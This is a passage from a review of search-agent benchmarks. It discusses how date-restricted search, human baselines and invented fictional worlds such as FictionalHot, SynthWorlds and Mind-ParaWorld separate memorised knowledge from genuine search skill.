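Search indexes can also lag behind the web, so a page put online last week may not appear in any search. *LiveBrowseComp* used a single search service and acknowledges that another index might give different results. Researchers could check for lag by testing the same downloaded models on the same questions a year later. The models would remember no more than before, so a higher score would suggest better coverage of the facts, unless the agents had found leaked answers.

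Old pages can also cause errors, because a recent change makes many existing pages wrong. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested this by adding misleading documents to the correct ones. GPT-5.4 mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly with only the correct documents, 64.6% with outdated ones added and 55.6% with a natural mixture of distractors added. These losses are well below 29 points, but they occurred even though the model had the correct documents.

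*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) offers a way to separate search-index problems from failures to use the evidence. It collected 225 facts that changed after the models' training cutoffs and saved one list of ten search results for nearly every fact. All the models worked from the same lists, so the search index could not explain differences between them. A similar saved collection for LiveBrowseComp would show how often the answer was in the search results but the agents missed it.

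### What the human solve rates rule out

The best evidence that LiveBrowseComp's questions are not harder than BrowseComp's comes from human annotators. *LiveBrowseComp* had a separate group of annotators attempt questions from both benchmarks using only web search, and required them to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones, and took similar amounts of time.

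The agents' average score fell by a relative 44%. If the recent questions were harder for people to the same degree, the annotators would have solved about 17% of them. Their actual solve rate is evidence against a large, general difference in difficulty, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of questions, which the paper does not report. If there were 100 questions from each benchmark, the difference between the two solve rates would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

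People left about 70% of the questions in each set unsolved, while the agents solved 64% of BrowseComp on average. Many of the questions that agents solved are therefore ones that people gave up on, and equal human solve rates can't show whether these are harder in the newer set.

People and agents also search differently. The agents received up to ten results per query and read pages as extracted text. A person can use a database's own search form, scroll through a gallery or watch a video. If recent facts appear more often in places like these, questions about recent facts would be harder for agents but not for people.

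The researchers write that the habit of guessing from memory does not affect human searchers. That is roughly right for facts this obscure, and it makes people a useful control.

EvoBrowseComp has no such control. Six people attempted 100 questions each with a two-hour limit and solved 24% of the English ones and 20% of the Chinese ones. Both rates are lower than the 30% for BrowseComp in the other study, but that study tested different people, and the EvoBrowseComp group did not receive any BrowseComp questions.

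### Restricting the search by date

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change which pages the agent can find. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave agents abstracts of major scientific papers with half or three-quarters of the words missing. The agents could search the web only up to a cutoff date, set three years before each paper's publication, at its publication, or three years after.

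The date affected how well the agents restored the text, but less so for more capable models. When a search found little, the agents relied on the model's parametric knowledge. The stronger models may have memorized more of these famous papers or been better at inferring missing words, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, are now several generations old.

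For a browsing benchmark, the same method would mean asking about a 2015 event while limiting the search to pages from before 2015. A correct answer would then have to come from memory or a good guess. This test would resemble the evidence-blocked test on BrowseComp-Plus, but with the whole web as the collection.

Ordinary date filters let through too much later information for this. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) checked Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71% of them, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Publishers often update old pages without changing their dates, and many pages link to newer stories.

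Tighter controls are possible in a narrower field. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research tasks, replaces general web search with tools for searching the scientific literature. The tools apply the date limit to every query, recheck the date of each returned record, and remove links to later papers that cite it. In 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 returned records had a date after the cutoff.

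### Subtracting the difficulty

Where old and new questions differ in difficulty, a searcher with no memory of the facts can serve as a yardstick:

effect of memory ≈ (agent's old score − agent's new score) − (yardstick's old score − yardstick's new score)

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) uses this approach on a benchmark in which agents must find the papers that inspired a piece of research. GPT-5.6 Sol's training cutoff falls between an older and a newer group of source papers, so its training data could include only the older ones. A plain search tool found 49% of the right papers in the older group and 63% in the newer one, so the older group was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the search tool by 0.07 on the older papers and 0.06 on the newer ones, so any exposure to the older papers in training gave it no detectable advantage. The result does not apply directly to BrowseComp, because the task is different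 and the newer group has only 23 papers.

With people as the baseline, the formula gives an effect of memory on BrowseComp of about 30 points, which is the average drop of 28.6 plus the one point by which people did better on the recent questions. This estimate is subject to all the doubts about comparing people with agents. A small model that searches competently but remembers little would be a better baseline, because it would use the same tools and index as the agents. Rousseau and colleagues tested several such models, which could answer almost none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents.

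Existing scores for one small model give a weak hint of what this test might find. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 30.5% on Liu and Zhu's BrowseComp sample and 29.2% on EvoBrowseComp's English questions, a drop of about one point. The three larger models in Wang and colleagues' comparison dropped by 23 to 28 points. Larger models would be expected to drop more if much of their BrowseComp scores came from memory. But the small model's two scores come from different set-ups, and the first may have been a poor fit for it, so the comparison needs repeating with the same tools and limits on both sets of questions.

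## Tests in invented worlds

Benchmarks of recent facts lose their protection against recall as developers train new models on later data. Benchmark builders can avoid this by making up the facts. No model can remember Ilse Varnholt, the fictional illustrator, because she never existed. If a builder also wrote the stamp catalogue, the crew list and the biography, a question about her would be a fair test of searching.

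WebDetective's masked Wikipedia hides the route to a real fact, and evidence-blocked search removes the fact's supporting documents. FictionalHot, Mind-ParaWorld and the Synthetic Web change the facts themselves.

### Old questions with new names

In *ReSeek*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) built FictionalHot to test their search agent, also called ReSeek. They took a random 10% of the questions from seven existing datasets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and had GPT-5 rewrite each one to be about an invented person or thing. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 kept each question's structure, made up a new answer, such as 2007 for an album's release, and wrote Wikipedia-style documents to support it. The researchers added these documents to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the agents to search.

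They also asked models the questions without search. Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.1% of them correctly, compared with 40.8% on TriviaQA, so memory was almost no help. These are its exact-match scores with different search methods:

| Method | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Average of the seven original sets | FictionalHot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 40.8% | 18.3% | 18.1% | 0.1% |
| One search, then an answer | 58.5% | 29.9% | 30.4% | 1.2% |
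| Search-R1 | 61.0% | 37.0% | 38.5% | 3.4% |
| ZeroSearch | 65.2% | 34.6% | 39.1% | 3.1% |
| ReSeek | 64.0% | 38.9% | 42.3% | 6.1% |

The scores with search are harder to explain. ReSeek scored 36 points lower on the fictional questions than on the original sets, a drop twice as large as the model's score on those sets without search. Memory may have helped the agent search as well as answer. Li and colleagues also trained ReSeek on questions from two of the original sets, which would raise its scores there. But an agent should easily find a page about Lila Starling when her name appears in the question, so 6.1% is surprisingly low.

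Another experiment suggests that the agent, ReSeek, was barely using the invented documents. When Li and colleagues replaced their document collection with Google, which has no pages about the fictional people, ReSeek's score fell only from 6.1% to 5.9%. If it had been finding its answers in those documents, its score should have fallen to almost zero, though Li and colleagues describe the result as expected. ReSeek may have been guessing, or some answers may have stayed the same when the names changed. In either case, 6.1% is a poor measure of how well it searches.

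The researchers also note that ReSeek scored almost the same with a 3-billion-parameter model (5.9%) as with the 7-billion one, and conclude that FictionalHot separates reasoning from stored knowledge. But the scores would also be similar if neither model could answer more than a few of the questions. Giving the models the right documents directly would show whether the questions are answerable.

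In the paper, two versions of ReSeek trained with a different algorithm scored 38.8% and 29.1% on FictionalHot, while the other six versions in the same comparison scored 5–6%. A misplaced decimal point would explain both high scores, since 3.9% and 2.9% would be much closer to the rest.

### The same world under two sets of names

FictionalHot changes the names, the facts and the documents together, so a lower score could come from any of them. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by building two versions of one world. They took connected facts from Wikidata and renamed everything consistently. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about the renamed world, and the researchers then put the real names back into the same sentences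 to create the second version. Each version has more than 6,000 documents and 1,200 multi-hop questions.

The difference between the two scores measures how much real names help:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

Without documents, six models scored about 20 out of 100 with real names and close to 0 with invented ones, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Allowing one search raised both scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When these two models could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 and 10.3 points smaller, respectively, than without documents, leaving very roughly 15 and 10 points.

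When the models had all the necessary documents, they did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better, so memory mainly helped them find the documents. But the search tool, which used GPT-5 mini to index the collection, also found the right documents less often in the invented world. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the search tool's knowledge rather than the agent's.

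Gu and colleagues also asked agents to get from one page to another by clicking links. In the real-name version, when agents could see only the links, 48% of GPT-5 mini's steps and 60% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's mentioned something the agent had not yet seen on any page. These figures fell to 35% and 15% when the agents could read the pages. In the invented version, the rate was zero. The difference is direct evidence that agents use memory to choose intermediate steps.

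An agent's training can change how much it relies on real names. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained small models to search fictional worlds, then tested them on the real-name and invented-name versions of SynthWorlds. Qwen2.5-3B scored 17.7 with real names and 9.9 with invented ones before training, and 34.6 and 34.2 afterwards. Training it on real Wikipedia questions instead widened the gap from 8 points to 11. The effect depends on the model, though, as Phi-4-mini's gap grew slightly after fictional training, from 7.0 to 8.4 points.

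### Questions about imagined futures

The 1,608 questions in Mind-ParaWorld are about invented future events involving real names. Chen, Shen and colleagues used language models to write them for *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026). The questions cover 19 categories, such as football teams, singers and car brands. One question asks whether Manchester United or Borussia Dortmund gets more playing time from players under 21 who move between the two clubs in the 2026/27 and 2027/28 seasons.

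A model breaks each question into atomic facts, the smallest pieces of information a solver could look up separately. In this example, these facts include the birth and transfer dates of two invented players. Ethan Graham plays 1,830 minutes for Dortmund and Milos Petrovic plays 540 for Manchester United, so the answer is Dortmund.

The benchmark has no stored web pages. When an agent searches, another model writes four news-style results from the atomic facts. It follows three rules:

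- If the query asks for one fact about one thing and matches an atomic fact, at least one result must state that fact.
- If the query is narrow but matches nothing, the results give only background.
- If the query combines several things or asks for a comparison, the results contain vague commentary and none of the facts.

An agent therefore cannot find the answer by searching for the whole question. It has to work out which facts it needs and search for them one at a time.

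Gemini 3 Pro checked 2,000 draft questions for contradictions and tested whether the answers followed from the facts. This removed 392 of them.

### Gathering evidence and combining it

The researchers tested models in three settings. In one, a model received all the atomic facts and could not search. In another, agents searched with instructions on writing narrow queries. In the hardest, agents received only the question and basic directions for using the search tool.

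| Model | Facts supplied | Guided search | Unguided search | Searches per question, unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindWatcher 32B | 85.0% | 44.2% | 38.6% | 8.7 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 82.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 10.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 67.2% | 34.3% | 25.4% | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.0% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 1.9 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 83.4% | 19.1% | 7.4% | 3.9 |
| Youtu Agent 7B | 67.9% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 0.7 |

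These models are much better at combining evidence than at gathering it. Qwen3-32B scored highest of them when given the facts, but it answered only 18.4% of the questions when it had to find the facts itself. The scores with facts supplied are high partly because the earlier check kept only questions Gemini could answer from those facts. That doesn't explain the size of the drop, since all three settings used the same questions.

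Many agents stopped searching too soon. Each search can match only one atomic fact, and 65% of the questions have six or more such facts, so an agent that averages 1.9 searches cannot collect all the facts for most questions.

Guidance added 6 to 12 points for every agent in the table except Youtu Agent, which hardly searched. This suggests the unguided scores partly measure how well agents work out an unusual search engine's rules. On the real web, someone may already have published the comparison an agent needs, and a broad query might find it. MindWatcher's lead also calls for some caution, because MindWatcher and the benchmark come from the same team.

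### Correct answers without the evidence

Chen, Shen and colleagues report no closed-book test. They argue that models must search because the answers are set in a future after the models' training cutoffs. Models can't remember such answers, but they can still guess. The transfer question names two clubs, so a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

Their results suggest that agents often answered correctly without all the evidence. For each question, the researchers recorded how much of it an agent had found:

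fact coverage = atomic facts found / atomic facts behind the question

If agents could answer correctly only after finding every fact, their accuracy could not exceed their average coverage. Gemini 3 Pro answered 18.4% of the questions correctly with an average coverage of 6.4%, so it gave at least 65% of its correct answers without finding every fact. For GPT-5, which answered 33.2% correctly with 19.2% coverage, the share was at least 42%.

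Some of these answers may still have been well supported, because an agent does not always need every fact to choose between two clubs. Youtu Agent is a clearer case of guessing. With the guided instructions, it made about one search for every 33 questions but answered 4.2% of them correctly.

General knowledge can also produce a good estimate. One question is how the basketball player De'Aaron Fox's shooting percentage close to the basket changes when the New York Knicks' Mitchell Robinson is off the court. In the paper's example, the agent searched four times and found no figures, and according to one generated result, public sources did not yet provide such detailed statistics. The agent estimated a difference of 15–20 percentage points, and the correct answer was 19.9.

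### Small artificial internets

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, invented the organisations, laws and events as well as the pages. They used GPT-5 to write four separate worlds, with 15,476 linked articles in total on 77 websites, including news, blog and research sites. They know which claims are true in each world, so they can grade every answer against an answer key. One question asks for the maximum fine under an invented law on autonomous agents.

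To exclude questions that a model could answer without searching, they asked GPT-5 each question four times without tools and removed those it got right at least twice. GPT-5 is a sensible choice because it wrote the worlds and may be unusually good at guessing what they contain. But the threshold is lenient, because it keeps questions that GPT-5 answered correctly once.

The filter left 587 questions. Agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds, and each model attempted every question ten times. In the standard test, GPT-5 scored 65.1%, o3 48.4%, o1 39.0% and GPT-4o 27.2%. The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, answered almost no questions correctly. This is odd for o4-mini, which is newer than GPT-4o, and may point to a fault in the set-up.

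People using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions from one world, so the questions are solvable and missing documents alone cannot explain GPT-5's errors. The human score may be slightly inflated because the participants also answered each question in a second version of the test and could have remembered what they found.

These results show that GPT-5 could answer many questions when it was unlikely to have memorized the answers. They do not show how much memory would have helped, because there is no matching world with real facts for comparison. An agent could also search well and still choose the wrong source, because 43% of the websites had low credibility and the generator had planted false claims.

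It is also unclear how much the questions require agents to combine evidence. Shah and Ozgur write that no single document contains a complete answer, but in their example about the fine, four articles each give the full amount.

### Control and repeatability

Researchers can check things in an invented world that they can't check on the live web. For *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) created about 3,600 linked fictional documents and wrote 15 search queries for each link. They kept a link only if at least five of the queries found the document it led to, so an agent's failure on one of their questions can't be due to a page that the search engine never returns. DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 69.4% of the simple questions and 47.6% of the complex ones.

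In Mind-ParaWorld, a model writes the search results during the test, so two agents that send the same query may read different text, whereas a fixed collection would give both the same results. Shah and Ozgur have not released their full collection, because others could use the generator to produce misinformation, and this makes their results harder to repeat.

Invented facts don't go out of date, but models can still learn them. SearchGym trained Qwen3-8B on about 41,000 questions from its invented world and tested it on other questions from the same world. The model's score on simple questions rose from 17.6% to 75.0%. Better searching probably explains much of the gain, but the model may also have learned some of the world's facts during training.

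Testing agents in a newly generated world would separate search skill from memorized facts. Kabra and colleagues tested their own agents this way, and the agents performed about as well in the unseen world as in their training world, which was the same size. Their software creates people, relationships and articles from fixed rules, without a language model, so another world costs almost nothing. New editions of a benchmark could also be much easier to compare, because the same rules should produce questions of similar difficulty.

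### Unrealistic pages and guessable answers

This control makes the tests less realistic. Lila Starling may have a page in FictionalHot's copy of Wikipedia, but the original articles about award ceremonies, record labels and other singers do not mention her. A real star of Taylor Swift's fame would appear in thousands of them. Agents on the real web can follow these connections, but they must also cope with outdated pages, videos and badly scanned documents. Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that their generated articles may be more uniform in style than real ones.

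Worlds generated by rules avoid the patterns a language model tends to produce, but they can contain other shortcuts. Kabra and colleagues added extra conditions to their training questions, such as a person's hobby. Some of these details were so rare that pasting the whole question into the search tool brought up the right articles. The agents learned to paste in the question instead of breaking it into steps, and then did worse on real questions.

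A language model that writes a world may favour certain names or round numbers, which would make the answers easier for it to guess. This may have happened with DeepSeek-V3.2 on EvoBrowseComp. GPT-5 wrote the Synthetic Web and also came first on it. GPT-5 may just be better at searching, but a second set of worlds written by another developer's model would test whether writing the first set gave it an advantage.

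Under the instructions for *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models memorise facts, the question writer must avoid answers that someone could deduce from real-world knowledge. A closed-book test would show whether the writer followed this instruction, as it would for LiveNewsBench's similar guidelines.

Invented names can also turn out to exist. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), a study of how models represent the limits of their knowledge, counted real and invented names in the text used to train the Pythia models. Depending on the type of name, the typical real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times and the typical invented name zero to two times. Generating names with a program mostly worked, but some of the generated names were already in the training text.

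### When real names bring back real facts

Mind-ParaWorld uses real names, which makes its questions more natural, but agents also draw on what they already know about those names. In one generated result, Fox plays for the Sacramento Kings in 2026–27, although the Kings traded him to San Antonio in February 2025. An agent that remembers the trade has good reason to distrust the page, even though the benchmark treats its contents as true.

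Gu and colleagues suggest that such interference explains why some models read documents more accurately when the names are invented. Their documents with real names mostly agreed with what the models knew, so the interference could be worse when documents contradict that knowledge.

Real names can also help, since someone who knows Fox's usual shooting percentage can make a better guess about an imagined season. Running Mind-ParaWorld's questions again with invented names would show which effect is larger. Comparing the results question by question would reveal both effects, even if they cancel out in the average.
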